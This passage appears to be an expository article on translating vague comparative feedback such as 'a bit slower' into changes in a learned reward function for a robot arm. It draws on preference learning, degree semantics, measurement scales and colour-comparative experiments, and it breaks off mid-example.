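# Translating Vague Comparative Corrections into Directions in a Learned Reward Space

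## Comparative corrections and learned reward functions

A comparative correction is feedback that asks a machine for more or less of some property than its last behaviour showed, such as "slower", "a bit more careful" or "farther from the stove". People often correct one another this way, and it suits robots too because the speaker needs no units or technical vocabulary. Many robots and language models learn by maximising a *reward function*, a rule that gives each behaviour a numerical score. These systems must therefore translate a correction that contains no numbers into a change in the reward function.

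In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a robot arm carries a full cup to its user at 0.8 metres per second. The user says "a bit slower". The user would be content at 0.6 m/s and would stop asking, but the robot has only its current speed and the user's words.

### Why systems learn rewards from people

Engineers often write reward functions by hand, but these are usually proxies for what they want. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) give the example of self-driving cars rewarded for the mean speed of traffic, as a proxy for good traffic flow. Cars that maximise mean speed may block the motorway's on-ramps. The designer then notices the bad behaviour, edits the reward function, retrains the system and looks for the next fault. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*,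 point out that even specialists work by this trial and error. Most people who will use a robot arm are not specialists.

Reward learning assumes that the person already has a reward function that the system does not know, and estimates it from what the person does, chooses or says.

### Features, weights and latent spaces

In its simplest form a reward is a weighted sum:

R = w · φ

Here φ (phi) is a list of *features*, the measurable properties of a behaviour, and w is a list of *reward weights*, one for each feature. More of a feature raises the score if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup across a cluttered table. Its features are the arm's distance from a laptop, its distance from a person, its height above the table and how upright the cup stays,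 each summed over the path. An engineer may write such features by hand, a system may learn them from data, or a language model may propose them from a description of the task.

A weighted sum of features keeps the computation manageable. Shi and Knox repeat an old argument that it limits the reward function little, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. A designer who wants large tilts to count far more than small ones can use the square of the tilt as the feature.

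For the cup, suppose there are only two features, speed and the duration of the delivery, and that the cup travels 1.2 metres at one of three speeds available to the arm. The user wants the coffee soon but without spilling, so both weights are negative, at −20 for each metre per second and −5 for each second.

| Speed | Duration | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m/s | 1.5 s | −16 − 7.5 = −23.5 |
| 0.6 m/s | 2.0 s | −12 − 10 = −22 |
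| 0.4 m/s | 3.0 s | −8 − 15 = −23 |

With these weights 0.6 m/s scores best, which matches the user's wishes. The robot's problem is that it does not know the weights.

If nobody lists tilt among the hand-made features, no setting of the weights can express a preference about tilt. A neural reward model doesn't need such a list. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) train one network to turn each moment of a robot's movement into a vector of unlabelled numbers, and another to score those vectors. The vectors occupy a *latent space*, in which similar behaviours should lie near each other. With suitable training, a phrase such as "move faster" can have a place there too. Latent vectors are harder to interpret than hand-made features. An engineer can read a weight of −20 on speed directly from the list, but the seventeenth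 coordinate of a latent vector has no name, and speed may be spread over many coordinates.

### What a choice between two behaviours reveals

The most common way to estimate a reward is to show a person two behaviours and ask which is better. A formula then has to connect the unseen rewards to the visible choice, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It is also standard in training language models, where, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes, developers fit a reward model to pairwise choices and then train the language model against it. For two behaviours A and B:

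P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Equal rewards give each option a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes the choice more predictable. In the table, the reward for 0.6 m/s is higher than the reward for 0.8 m/s by −22 − (−23.5) = 1.5, so the formula gives the slower delivery a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82%. A user with exactly these weights would still pick the faster delivery about once in five or six tries, through inattention or indecision. To learn the reward function, the system adjusts the weights, or the network, until the formula's probabilities fit the recorded choices.

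The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every score in the table leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. A score of −22 therefore has meaning only in comparison with another score. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

The size of the gap is also less certain than it looks, because it depends on an assumption about noise. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a more general model of noisy judgement, and one step in the derivation fixes the unit of reward by setting the scale of the noise to exactly 1. If the user is twice as erratic, the gap counts for half as much and the 82% falls to 68%. But a user with a noise scale of 1 and weights of −10 and −5/2 would also choose the slower delivery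 68% of the time, and no number of further choices could tell the two users apart. Researchers therefore fix the scale by convention. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) infer how individual users weigh different qualities of generated text. They require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, and they estimate the noise separately. Merker and colleagues instead cap the length of the weight vector. They also let the noise vary by feature, since a person who watched the cup and ignored the clock has given no information about duration.

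If the user made no errors, their choices would reveal less about the sizes of the weights. Preferring 0.6 to 0.8 m/s would show that the penalty on speed is at least 2.5 times the penalty on duration, and preferring 0.6 to 0.4 m/s would show that it is at most 5 times as large. Further questions could narrow that range, but they could not distinguish weights of −20 and −5 from weights of −200 and −50; as Shi and Knox put it, only the direction of the weight vector matters. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves the general result that error-free choices reveal only the order of the options. Noisy choices can also reveal sizes, because the rate of mistakes shows how close two options are. But this requires unlimited data and noise of exactly the assumed form, and real people provide neither.

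A reward gap of 1.5 units does not correspond to a fixed amount of speed, comfort or anything else a user could have in mind. If a designer decides that "a bit" in "a bit slower" means half a unit of reward, how far the arm slows down depends on an assumption about human error.

### Commands, demonstrations, choices and corrections

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, make kinds of feedback easier to compare by treating each as a choice from a set of options. A command such as "carry it at 0.6 m/s" picks out the behaviours that satisfy it, whatever the arm was doing before. In a demonstration, the user guides the arm along the desired path, implicitly choosing it from every path the arm could take. Demonstrations are informative, but Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language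 Feedback*, note that repeated demonstrations are slow and difficult to give. Choosing between two options is easy, but it yields at most one bit of information and doesn't explain the user's preference. For a comparative correction, the user needs to watch only one behaviour, and the options are all the things they might have said about it. Yang and colleagues use these alternatives to infer that when someone says "move farther from the stove" rather than mentioning speed or height, changing the distance from the stove would probably bring the largest improvement. The correction identifies a property and whether to increase or decrease it, but not by how much.

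None of these is the most informative in every case. Jeon and colleagues show a case in which one demonstration rules out more reward functions than one choice does. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choices narrow the possibilities further than demonstrations or corrections, which seems to conflict with that result. But its proof covers choices over all pairs of paths, including pairs with different starting points, and its corrections are corrected paths, not phrases. A user waiting for a cup of coffee will answer a handful of questions at most, so the comparison between one demonstration and one choice is more relevant here.

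In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) ask people for an amount by replacing the two-way choice with a slider on which users mark how strongly they prefer one path. The slider measures how much *better* a path is, but not how much slower it should be, which is what "a bit slower" describes.

### Three meanings of "direction"

It is natural to say that "slower" gives the system a direction, but the word can refer to three different things.

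The simplest kind of direction is a direction in behaviour. If a robot arm moves at 0.8 m/s and should move more slowly, the change is measured in metres per second, and anyone with a stopwatch can check it.

A direction in latent space is a vector. *PolyGandr* (2026) describes a tool for steering generative models in which the vector for hair length is the difference between the average positions of short-haired and long-haired examples. Adding this vector to a new example should change its hair length. The user separately chooses how much of the vector to add, using a slider.

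Moving the reward weights in a given direction changes behaviour indirectly, by changing the scoring rule. In the cup example, the weight on speed becomes more negative, and the planner then looks for the best path under the new rule.

A step of a given length in one of these need not produce a proportionate step in the others, as the cup example shows. With the weight on duration held at −5, 0.8 m/s remains the best of the three speeds as the penalty on speed rises from zero to 12.5. Just past 12.5 the arm drops to 0.6 m/s, and past 25 it drops to 0.4. The user therefore sees no change when the penalty rises from 1 to 12, but a rise from 12 to 13 slows the arm by a quarter. If the arm could take any speed, the jumps would disappear, but the relation would still be nonlinear, because halving the speed would take four times the penalty.

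Real planners behave in much the same way. Botros, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Bounded Approximation of Pareto Fronts in Robot Planning Problems*, computed paths between a fixed start and goal that traded length against jerkiness. Evenly spaced weights produced many similar paths and covered the rest of the range poorly. *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction* (2025) reports a more extreme case from simulated human arm movements. In a reaction task, varying the weight on distance across three orders of magnitude hardly changed the trained behaviour, but only when the reward included no penalty for effort. With an effort penalty, the balance between the two terms mattered, and too heavy a penalty could make the arm fail the task. So even for a single feature, how much a given weight affects behaviour depends on the other terms in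 the reward.

Latent directions have the same problem. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) studied what happens when a language model's internal vectors are pushed farther along a chosen direction, and checked their theory on eleven models. Too small a push has no visible effect, too large a push ruins the output, and in between, the effect does not always grow with the push. The particular curves may not carry over from text generators to robot arms, but even with a correct latent direction for "slower", a longer step probably does not always mean a slower arm.

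### What "a bit slower" leaves open

The user with the cup has left at least five things unsettled:

- **The property.** "Slower" might concern the arm's average speed, its peak speed, or the jolt as it stops in front of the user, which is when coffee tends to spill.
- **The anchor**, meaning the behaviour from which the change is measured. The 0.8 m/s just seen is the likely one, but if the arm sped up halfway, the user may be reacting only to the fast part.
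- **The size of the change.** Both 0.75 and 0.6 m/s are slower than 0.8, and only one of them would content this user.
- **The stopping point.** After a first reduction the robot does not know whether silence means satisfaction or resignation.
- **The scope.** Jeon and colleagues argue that when someone pushes a robot away, the robot should learn about that person's preferences in general and not merely alter its current movement. The same seems right for speech, but how general is general? The user may want a slower arm for every full cup, or for hot drinks only, and would probably be annoyed to find it creeping along with an empty one.

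## What a comparative says and what it leaves out

The grammar of "slower" leaves open some of what the user with the cup did not specify. Degree semantics, the branch of linguistics that studies words such as "tall" and "slow", describes what such words specify and what the listener has to supply.

### Degrees and differences

"Slow" is a *gradable adjective*, which means its property comes in degrees. A delivery can be very slow or fairly slow. On the most common theory, a gradable adjective relates a thing to *degrees*, which are values on a scale. Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, defines a scale as a set of degrees, an order on them and a dimension, such as height or speed. A measure function assigns each thing its degree, such as 0.8 m/s for the last delivery of the cup.

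"Fast" and "slow" share a dimension but run in opposite directions. Haruta, Mineshima and Bekki (2019), in *A CCG-based Compositional Semantics and Inference System for Comparatives*, wrote a program that proves what follows from English sentences containing comparatives, and they needed a formula for each direction. For the cup these become:

fast(x, d): speed(x) ≥ d

slow(x, d): speed(x) ≤ d

A delivery at 0.6 m/s is therefore slow to degree 0.6, and also to degree 0.7 and degree 0.8. A delivery at 0.8 m/s is slow to degree 0.8 but not to degree 0.7. The comparative is true when at least one degree separates the two deliveries in this way:

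x is slower than y: there is a d such that slow(x, d) and not slow(y, d)

For the cup this amounts to speed(x) < speed(y). Other linguists compare the two end degrees directly, which gives the same answer here. Haruta and colleagues chose the first version because it is easier for a theorem prover to handle.

When the speaker states the difference, the formula has to include it. "Mary is 2 inches taller than Harry" means that whatever height Harry reaches, Mary reaches that height plus two inches. For "slow" the sign changes:

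x is 0.2 m/s slower than y: for every d, if slow(y, d), then slow(x, d − 0.2)

If y is the delivery at 0.8 m/s, x must travel at 0.6 m/s or less, so 0.3 m/s also satisfies the formula. *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives* (Klein, 1980) discusses the same uncertainty in "six foot tall". One speaker can say that Mona is six foot tall and add that she is in fact six foot three, but another can reject the first statement because she is taller than that. A user who gives a robot a number probably means that number and not a minimum.

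"Slower" on its own has no number. In von Stechow's *Comparing Semantic Theories of Comparison* the rule for the comparative has two places for degrees, one for the degree named after "than" and one for the difference that the speaker adds to it. In "Ede is taller than Otto" nobody states the difference, so the rule asks only for some amount above zero, which the context has to supply. "Plato is more boring" leaves out both degrees. "Slower", said to a robot, is like the sentence about Plato. The first gap is the anchor and the second is the size of the change. If the anchor is the delivery just seen, then:

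speed(next delivery) = 0.8 − k, where k > 0

These formulas define when a statement is true, but a correction is a request. Under the obvious extension, the robot has complied if "this delivery is slower" would be true of its next attempt. Both 0.79 m/s and a crawl pass that test. Adding "a bit" discourages the crawl but doesn't specify which speed between the two is wanted.

### "Slower" does not mean "slow"

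The *positive form* is the plain adjective, as in "the arm is slow". It looks simpler than the comparative, but in degree semantics it needs an extra ingredient, because everything that moves has some speed and so is slow to some degree. The philosopher Max Cresswell, whose 1976 theory Klein summarises, proposed that a tall man is one whose height lies at the top end of the heights of men. Von Stechow requires a height above the average for the group, and leaves it to empirical research to find out what "average" amounts to. Haruta and colleagues simply write a threshold:

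x is slow: speed(x) ≤ θ(C)

Here C is the *comparison class*, the set of things the speaker judges x against, and θ(C) is the *standard*, the degree x must reach to count as slow among them. The speaker often doesn't state C, and even the noun being modified may not determine it. In von Stechow's example, a "fat young scholar" may be fat for a young scholar or fat for a scholar of any age.

Suppose the standard θ for "slow" is 0.3 m/s among arms carrying full cups and 1.0 m/s among factory arms. Then deliveries at 0.6 and 0.8 m/s are both slow for a factory arm, and neither is slow for an arm with a full cup. The delivery at 0.6 m/s is the slower one in either case. The formula for the comparative doesn't contain θ, so the comparative implies nothing about θ. A user who says "slower" may not think 0.8 m/s is fast, and may not want a slow delivery.

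"Carry it slowly" is vague because the robot has to guess θ. With "slower", a stopwatch is enough to check whether the robot complied, and the only borderline cases come from measurement error. "Slower" is still vague about k and about the user's unstated goal, the *target degree*. This user's target is 0.6 m/s, which is not slow by the standard for full cups.

Language models have wrongly inferred the positive form of an adjective from its comparative. For *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?*, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025) wrote 4,304 problems in which a model reads one or more premises and decides whether another sentence follows from them, contradicts them or does neither. They made about 60 problems from each template by changing the names, adjectives and numbers, so that a model could not rely on familiarity with particular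 words. They tested GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Swallow, a Llama model with further training on Japanese, and asked the question in nine ways.

In one template, the premise is "Taro is heavier than Hanako" and the conclusion is "Taro is heavy". The right answer is "unknown", but the models often answered "yes". Mikami and colleagues suspect that the errors came from the wording shared by the premise and conclusion. Japanese adjectives have no ending like the English "-er", so the conclusion is just the premise without "than Hanako". Models might therefore make this error less often in English. "Yes" was also the right answer to 59% of all the problems, so a model biased toward "yes" could still score fairly well.

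GPT-4o was the most accurate model overall, and larger models beat smaller ones, but every model's accuracy changed with the wording of the question. One solved example from the same template helped all three models that received one. When the example looked similar but had a different answer, GPT-4o still improved slightly, whereas Llama did worse and Swallow much worse. This suggests that Swallow, at least, was partly copying the example's answer.

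Some of the hardest problems involved *izyoo-ni*, a Japanese expression for "more than" that presupposes the second thing also has the property. If Taro is heavier than Hanako in this sense, Hanako is heavy. Even with a solved example, GPT-4o got only 4.9% of these problems right, and 23% when the prompt also asked it to write out the logical formulas first. Llama had similar trouble with "heavier than Jiro or Saburo", where its accuracy rose from zero to 14.8%. Its formulas were mostly correct and most of its errors came in the reasoning afterwards, so a system can translate a comparative correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

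These models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have replaced them, so their scores don't indicate current error rates. The mistake is still worth testing for, because a robot that made it could slow the cup to 0.3 m/s for a user who wanted 0.6. The test also left out adjectives such as "wet", whose scales have an end, unlike the scale for "slow". The inference is valid for these adjectives: if one towel is wetter than another, it is wet.

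### "Too fast" and "not slow enough"

A user who says "too fast" instead of "slower" has brought in a purpose. The arm is too fast *for* something, such as keeping the coffee in the cup. If L(P) is the highest speed at which purpose P is still achievable, then:

x is too fast for P: speed(x) > L(P)

x is slow enough for P: speed(x) ≤ L(P)

"Not slow enough" is true in the same cases as "too fast" if the purpose is the same, but people would use the two on different occasions. "Not slow enough" suits a user who has already asked the robot to slow down and seen it slow down too little, so the robot can also infer that its first change was in the right direction.

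A user who says "slower" may find 0.8 m/s acceptable but prefer something gentler, whereas "too fast" rules out 0.8 m/s. If the coffee spills above 0.65 m/s, "too fast" stops being true at 0.65 m/s. A robot that knows the purpose can find this limit by practising with a cup of water, but it can't find the k in "slower" that way.

Knowing the limit doesn't tell the listener which speed below it the user wants. This user prefers 0.6 m/s, perhaps to leave a margin, while 0.1 m/s would keep the coffee in the cup but deliver it cold. People also rarely state the purpose. "Too fast" might refer to spilling the coffee, making noise or making the user nervous, each with its own limit. Von Stechow points out a similar gap in "must", which has one visible argument but also depends on background assumptions that the context supplies. To interpret "It must go slower", the listener therefore needs to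 know how much slower and which background assumptions apply.

Representing a limit also requires a different reward. The weighted sum used for the cup subtracts 20 points for each extra metre per second, however fast the arm is already moving. To represent "too fast to avoid spilling", a designer would want a feature that is zero up to 0.65 m/s and increases above that speed.

### Klein's alternative

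Klein thought the meaning of a comparative should come from the meaning of the adjective's positive form, because English makes "taller" out of "tall" and the positive is the simpler form in many languages. He objected to degree theories, which instead add an unpronounced element to "tall" to account for its standard. He also thought Cresswell's theory was circular, because it defined Bill's degree of tallness as the set of all things exactly as tall as Bill, which already assumes that we understand comparisons of height.

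In Klein's own account an adjective sorts the members of a comparison class into those that definitely have the property, those that definitely lack it and a gap in between. The result depends on the class. If someone has to sort two blocks into tall and short, the larger counts as tall. If several much larger blocks join them, the same block counts as short, and Klein insists that the first judgement was not an error. The comparative then needs no degrees:

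x is slower than y: there is some set X, within the comparison class, in which x counts as slow and y counts as not slow

The set containing only the two deliveries is enough. In that set, 0.6 m/s is slow and 0.8 m/s is not, regardless of how either speed would be classified in a larger set.

Without further rules, someone could call x slow and y not slow in one set and do the reverse in another. Klein therefore adds two constraints. First, if the adjective can distinguish any members of a set, at least one member must have the property and at least one must lack it. Second, if x is slow and y is not slow in one set, then in any other set that contains both, x must be slow if y is, and y must be not slow if x is not slow.

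These constraints are enough to produce an ordering. Suppose a delivery at 0.4 m/s is slower than one at 0.6, and the one at 0.6 is slower than one at 0.8. In a set containing all three, at least one must count as slow, and whichever it is, the second constraint makes 0.4 slow as well. At least one must also count as not slow, so by the same reasoning 0.8 is not slow. Therefore 0.4 is slower than 0.8. The argument uses the numbers only to name the deliveries.

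Klein also allows for adjectives with several criteria. Suppose cleverness consists of skill with numbers, at which Sue is better, and skill with people, at which Dick is better. If the context doesn't determine how to weigh the two skills, "Sue is cleverer than Dick" is neither true nor false. The same would hold for "more careful" if a robot tilts the cup less but passes closer to the user's face. It can hold even for "slower", if one delivery has the lower average speed and the other the lower peak speed.

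Von Stechow replied that a parameter may be necessary even if speakers leave it unsaid. He argued that if either form depends on the other, "tall" means "taller than x", with the context supplying x. His main objection was that, despite trying hard, he could find no way to express amounts such as "six inches taller" or "twice as fat" in Klein's system. Sorting people also doesn't explain "Ede is more tall than broad", which compares two measurements of one person.

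The objection about amounts shows that Klein's account of the comparative is incomplete, but perhaps not that it is wrong. Klein builds lengths such as six foot from comparisons, and Solt notes that a theorist can add scales to an account like his. She also cites the linguist Christopher Kennedy's arguments for degrees, and describes the debate as unsettled.

### What a system can learn from comparatives alone

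The two accounts differ on which form is basic, but under both, comparatives alone cannot teach a system the positive form. Suppose the user has correctly ranked deliveries at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m/s by saying which was slower than which. In degree semantics, the standard for "slow" could still be 0.3 m/s or 0.7 m/s, because moving it changes none of the three comparisons. In Klein's account, the user could go on to call only the first delivery slow, call the first two slow, or remain undecided about the second. All three options satisfy Klein's constraints and fit the ranking.

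To learn "slow", the system needs some data that contain the positive form, because more comparatives wouldn't help. But it may not need to learn "slow" to satisfy this user. If the user says "slower" at 0.8 m/s and "faster" at 0.5 m/s, the target lies between those speeds, and more corrections can narrow the range. This works only while the user has one fixed target and keeps correcting. A user who only says "slower" gives the robot upper limits but no lower one. The standard for "slow" matters when somebody says "keep it slow" or when the robot has to decide what the correction implies for an empty cup.

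The accounts suggest different starting points for an engineer. Degree semantics assumes a scale, which suits speed, because the arm already measures it and only k is missing. The arm has no comparable sensor for "careful", so an engineer could use something closer to Klein's procedure, showing people small sets of behaviours, asking which ones are careful, and assembling an ordering from the answers. If people use different criteria, some pairs will have no agreed order. Even a complete ordering doesn't show how much more careful one behaviour is than another, so it isn't yet enough to interpret "a bit more careful".

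### Which scale each phrase needs

Measurement theory, which studies how numbers can represent properties, has names for these levels. Solt takes three of them from the psychologist S. S. Stevens and matches them to phrases about buildings. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the values is meaningful, which is enough to say that the Empire State Building is taller than the Washington Monument. An *interval* scale also has meaningful distances between values, which "695 feet taller" requires. A *ratio* scale also has a non-arbitrary zero, which "twice as tall" requires.

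The phrases for the cup line up in much the same way:

| Phrase | What the scale must provide | Level |
|---|---|---|
| "slower" | an order | ordinal |
| "a bit slower" | a distinction between small and large differences | more than ordinal; interval is enough |
| "0.2 m/s slower" | differences in a unit | interval |
| "half as fast" | ratios, counted from a true zero | ratio |

In von Stechow's rules, "more" adds a difference and "as" multiplies, so "half as fast" turns 0.8 m/s into 0.4 m/s without anyone choosing a k. Multiplication needs a true zero. For example, 20°C is ten degrees warmer than 10°C but not twice as warm, because 0°C is only the point where water freezes.

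A ratio scale can be built from a way of adding quantities. If people stack one object on another, the height of the stack is the sum of the two heights. With one object's height as the unit, every other height is a number of units. Speeds could be added by laying end to end the distances that two arms cover in one second. The direction of the adjective may also matter. Solt reports a proposal that "short", unlike "tall", uses a scale with no fixed zero, which would explain why "twice as short" sounds wrong. "Twice as slow" should then sound wrong too, but people do say it, usually to mean half the speed, so a robot should accept it.

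Evaluative words are harder to place. Solt observes that "twice as beautiful" is good English, which should mean that beauty has a ratio scale, but it is unclear what combining two people's beauty would involve. "2.14 times as beautiful" sounds absurd, although "2.14 times as tall" does not. Solt concludes that the usual levels of measurement don't capture all the differences between scales in language. "Twice as careful" is probably like "twice as beautiful". It means a lot more careful, and a robot that doubled some internal number would be interpreting it too literally.

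A coordinate in a learned latent space is such an internal number. Suppose a network learns a coordinate for slowness purely from judgements of which delivery was slower, and gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 m/s the values 1, 2 and 3, with speed falling evenly in between. Squaring the coordinate gives 1, 4 and 9, which preserves the order and so fits the judgements equally well. Suppose the designer also defines "a bit slower" as a quarter of the way from the first value to the last. The robot then moves to 1.5 in the first version, which is 0.7 m/s, and to 3 in the second, which is about 0.65 m/s. The user's words and the data are the same in both versions, so the difference in speed comes from an arbitrary choice of numbers.

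Training on order alone supports only "slower", and given the uneven effects Taimeskhanov and colleagues found, it may not support even that everywhere. A system can always add half a unit to a coordinate, but the result has a stable meaning only if equal steps correspond to equal differences in some quantity.

Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model come closer to an interval scale, because the sizes of their differences can be compared if the model's assumption about noise is right. But these are differences in reward, not speed, and "half as good" has no meaning because the scale has no fixed zero.

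For speed, an engineer can fix this by running the arm at many values of the coordinate, timing each delivery and recording which value produces which speed. If each value gives a repeatable speed, the robot can work out "0.2 m/s slower" or "half as fast" in metres per second and then look up the coordinate. Carefulness can't be timed, so a designer could instead ask people how large the differences between behaviours seem. The designer would then have to check that the answers add up like distances. If B is a little more careful than A, and C a little more careful than B, the rated difference between A and C should equal the sum of the other two.

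## Finding the property a word refers to and its direction from the starting point

Before a robot can decide how much to slow down, it has to recognise that "slower" refers to speed and means less of it. An engineer can record this as a property and a sign, so "slower" becomes (speed, −1) and "farther from the stove" becomes (distance to the stove, +1).

If the robot has a short, fixed list of properties, a language model can pick the one a correction refers to. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms without changing their control networks. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence about it. GPT-5 mini then assigns each clause to one of seven dimensions (three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper) and adds a sign, a rough size and a time window. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward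 push during that second. When the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the arm began to miss its grasps. In both tests that kept the same object, one sentence per failing run raised its successes from 10 in 30 to 30 in 30.

The fixed list also limits what a person can correct. More than 70% of the instructions on which the simulated arms failed involved a wrong target or plan, and a person can't express "the other bowl" as a push in some direction. The list omits "slower" too, since none of the seven dimensions is speed and slowing the arm means shrinking its movements in whichever direction it is going.

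### Opposite pairs

"Faster" and "slower" can be represented with one property, as in the formulas of Haruta and colleagues, so a system that has learned "slower" should be able to get "faster" by changing the sign.

The sign is harder to get right for a system that relies on *word embeddings*, which are lists of numbers computed from the contexts in which a word appears. People use "faster" and "slower" in much the same sentences, so their embeddings can be very similar. *Grounding learning of modifier dynamics* (Han, Schulz and Cohn, 2019) describes a related problem in a network that adjusts colours. "Greeny" did not appear in the training data, and the network treated it more like "bluey" than like "green" or "greenish", because colour words ending in "-y" have similar embeddings. With "slower", a similar error could make the robot speed up. A language model that reads the whole sentence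 is probably less prone to such errors.

### Learning "darker" as a vector

Colour is convenient for studying comparatives because a colour on a screen is three numbers, for red, green and blue (RGB), each between 0 and 255. *‘Lighter’ Can Still Be Dark* (Winn and Muresan, 2018) introduced the idea of learning comparative colour words as vectors, and *ColorRef* (2026), an experiment on revising colours, cites it for this idea. Winn and Muresan's network takes a starting colour and a word such as "darker" and produces a vector in RGB space. Every colour along the vector should satisfy the comparison.

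Their data came from an online survey in which people typed names for colours. The cleaned version has 821 names, with about 600 colour samples for each. It contains no comparatives, so Winn and Muresan derived them from plain adjectives. For example, the average colour that people called "light blue" should be lighter than the colours they called "blue", which gives the tuple (blue, "lighter", light blue). They left out names such as "cobalt blue", since people don't think of it as "more cobalt" than ordinary blue. This produced 415 tuples with 79 starting colours and 81 comparatives. Because people in the survey were only naming colours, the data show the direction of "lighter" from blue but not how much lighter anybody wanted.

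The network has two layers. It receives word embeddings of 300 numbers each, with room for two words in case the comparative is something like "more electric". The starting colour is only three numbers and could easily get lost among these, so Winn and Muresan fed it into both layers. If r is the starting colour, t the average target colour and v the arrow, training has two aims:

direction: make the cosine similarity between v and t − r as high as possible

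length: make the distance between r + v and t as small as possible

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two arrows and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. In one example from Han and colleagues, "darker" changes the red (229, 0, 0) to (132, 0, 0), so the ideal arrow is (−97, 0, 0).

Winn and Muresan trained the network on 271 tuples and tested it under five conditions. Even when the names had appeared in training, the test used new samples of the starting colour. Delta-E measures how different two colours look to the human eye, so a lower value is better. The last column gives the scores that Han and colleagues obtained when they trained the same model for longer.

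| Test condition | Tuples | Cosine similarity | Delta-E | Cosine after longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing seen in training | 271 | 0.68 | 6.1 | 0.953 |
| Colour and word seen, but not together | 29 | 0.68 | 7.9 | 0.771 |
| New starting colour | 63 | 0.40 | 11.4 | 0.767 |
| New word | 41 | 0.41 | 10.5 | 0.637 |
| Both new | 11 | −0.21 | 15.9 | 0.358 |
| Overall | 415 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.856 |

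A cosine of 0.65 is an angle of about 49 degrees, so the typical predicted direction was only roughly right. The overall score also relies partly on examples seen before, because 271 of the 415 test tuples had appeared in training. For new starting colours, the cosine was 0.40, or about 66 degrees. When both the colour and the word were new, the average prediction pointed slightly away from the target, though there were only 11 such tuples. Words that mention another colour, such as "bluer", caused more of the failures than words like "lighter".

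Winn and Muresan describe a Delta-E below 7 as a very small difference to the human eye, but their scale classes anything from 2 to 10 as perceivable. Delta-E can also be fairly low when the direction is wrong, because if the target is close to the starting colour, a short step the wrong way still ends up fairly near the target.

Han and colleagues concluded that the original training had stopped too early. They ran 2,000 passes through the data instead of Winn and Muresan's 800, and every cosine rose. The −0.21 is therefore weak evidence that the approach fails on new words, but a large gap remained between familiar and unfamiliar material.

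Wu and Ong (2020), in *Pragmatically Informative Color Generation by Grounding Contextual Modifiers*, tried to improve on this by generating several candidate colours and favouring those from which a simulated listener could work out the starting colour. They reached 0.859 overall and 0.564 when both colour and word were new. They compared the overall score with the original 0.65, but it is only 0.003 higher than the retrained model's 0.856. The improvement on new material is larger, but the simulated listener contributed little to it, since their model already scored 0.552 without the listener.

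The network can also work in reverse, suggesting words for a given change. Given a green and a dark green, it suggested "truer", "deeper" and "darker". For a purple and a soft purple, "softer" ranked ninth, behind words with similar meanings and directions. Several words can have nearly the same direction, so one observed change often isn't enough to tell which word a person would use.

### Why the direction depends on the start

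If "darker" means moving toward black, which is (0, 0, 0) in RGB, its direction depends on the starting colour. The standard web values for teal are (0, 128, 128) and for pink (255, 192, 203). Teal has no red, so it reaches black by losing equal amounts of green and blue, while pink has to lose all three, and red most of all. The two directions are about 42 degrees apart. Subtracting 128 from pink's green and blue, the change that turns teal black, gives (255, 64, 75), which is a bright red rather than a dark pink. Winn and Muresan show that a "darker" trained on pinks and applied to a teal gives a different range of colours from a "darker" trained on teals.

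One fixed vector per word therefore doesn't work in RGB. Han and colleagues tried two remedies. The first stores a destination for the word and moves part of the way toward it:

t = r + α(m − r)

For "darker", m is close to black, and α is the fraction of the distance to cover, between 0 and 1. The arrow now changes with r. The second remedy is to describe each colour by hue, saturation and brightness (HSV). For many words, the arrows from different starting colours are nearly parallel in these coordinates, so a single vector per word is a better approximation.

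The HSV model scored 0.945 on new starting colours, compared with 0.767 for the retrained RGB network. But it was worse at lengths, and its overall Delta-E was 7.5, compared with 5.6 for the RGB network. Wu and Ong later retrained the HSV model and got only 0.424 on new starting colours, so its advantage in direction may depend on details of the training.

The same thing happens with the arm if the system describes its motion by a sideways and an upward velocity. Subtracting 0.2 m/s from the sideways velocity slows an arm that is moving sideways from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s. If the arm is moving straight up at 0.8 m/s, the same subtraction makes it drift to one side and speeds it up to about 0.82 m/s. In these coordinates, "slower" points toward zero velocity, much as "darker" points toward black. If speed itself is a coordinate, subtracting 0.2 works whichever way the arm is moving. A fixed vector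 for a word is reliable only when the coordinates contain the property in this way. In a latent space, an engineer would have to check this by applying the vector from many starting points.

### Words that bundle several properties

"Slower" at least refers mainly to one thing. "Gentler" could mean a lower speed, a softer stop or both, and people may weigh these differently. Suppose the arm carries the cup at 0.8 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and the robot can offer two alternatives:

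- Delivery A travels at 0.5 m/s and brakes just as hard as before.
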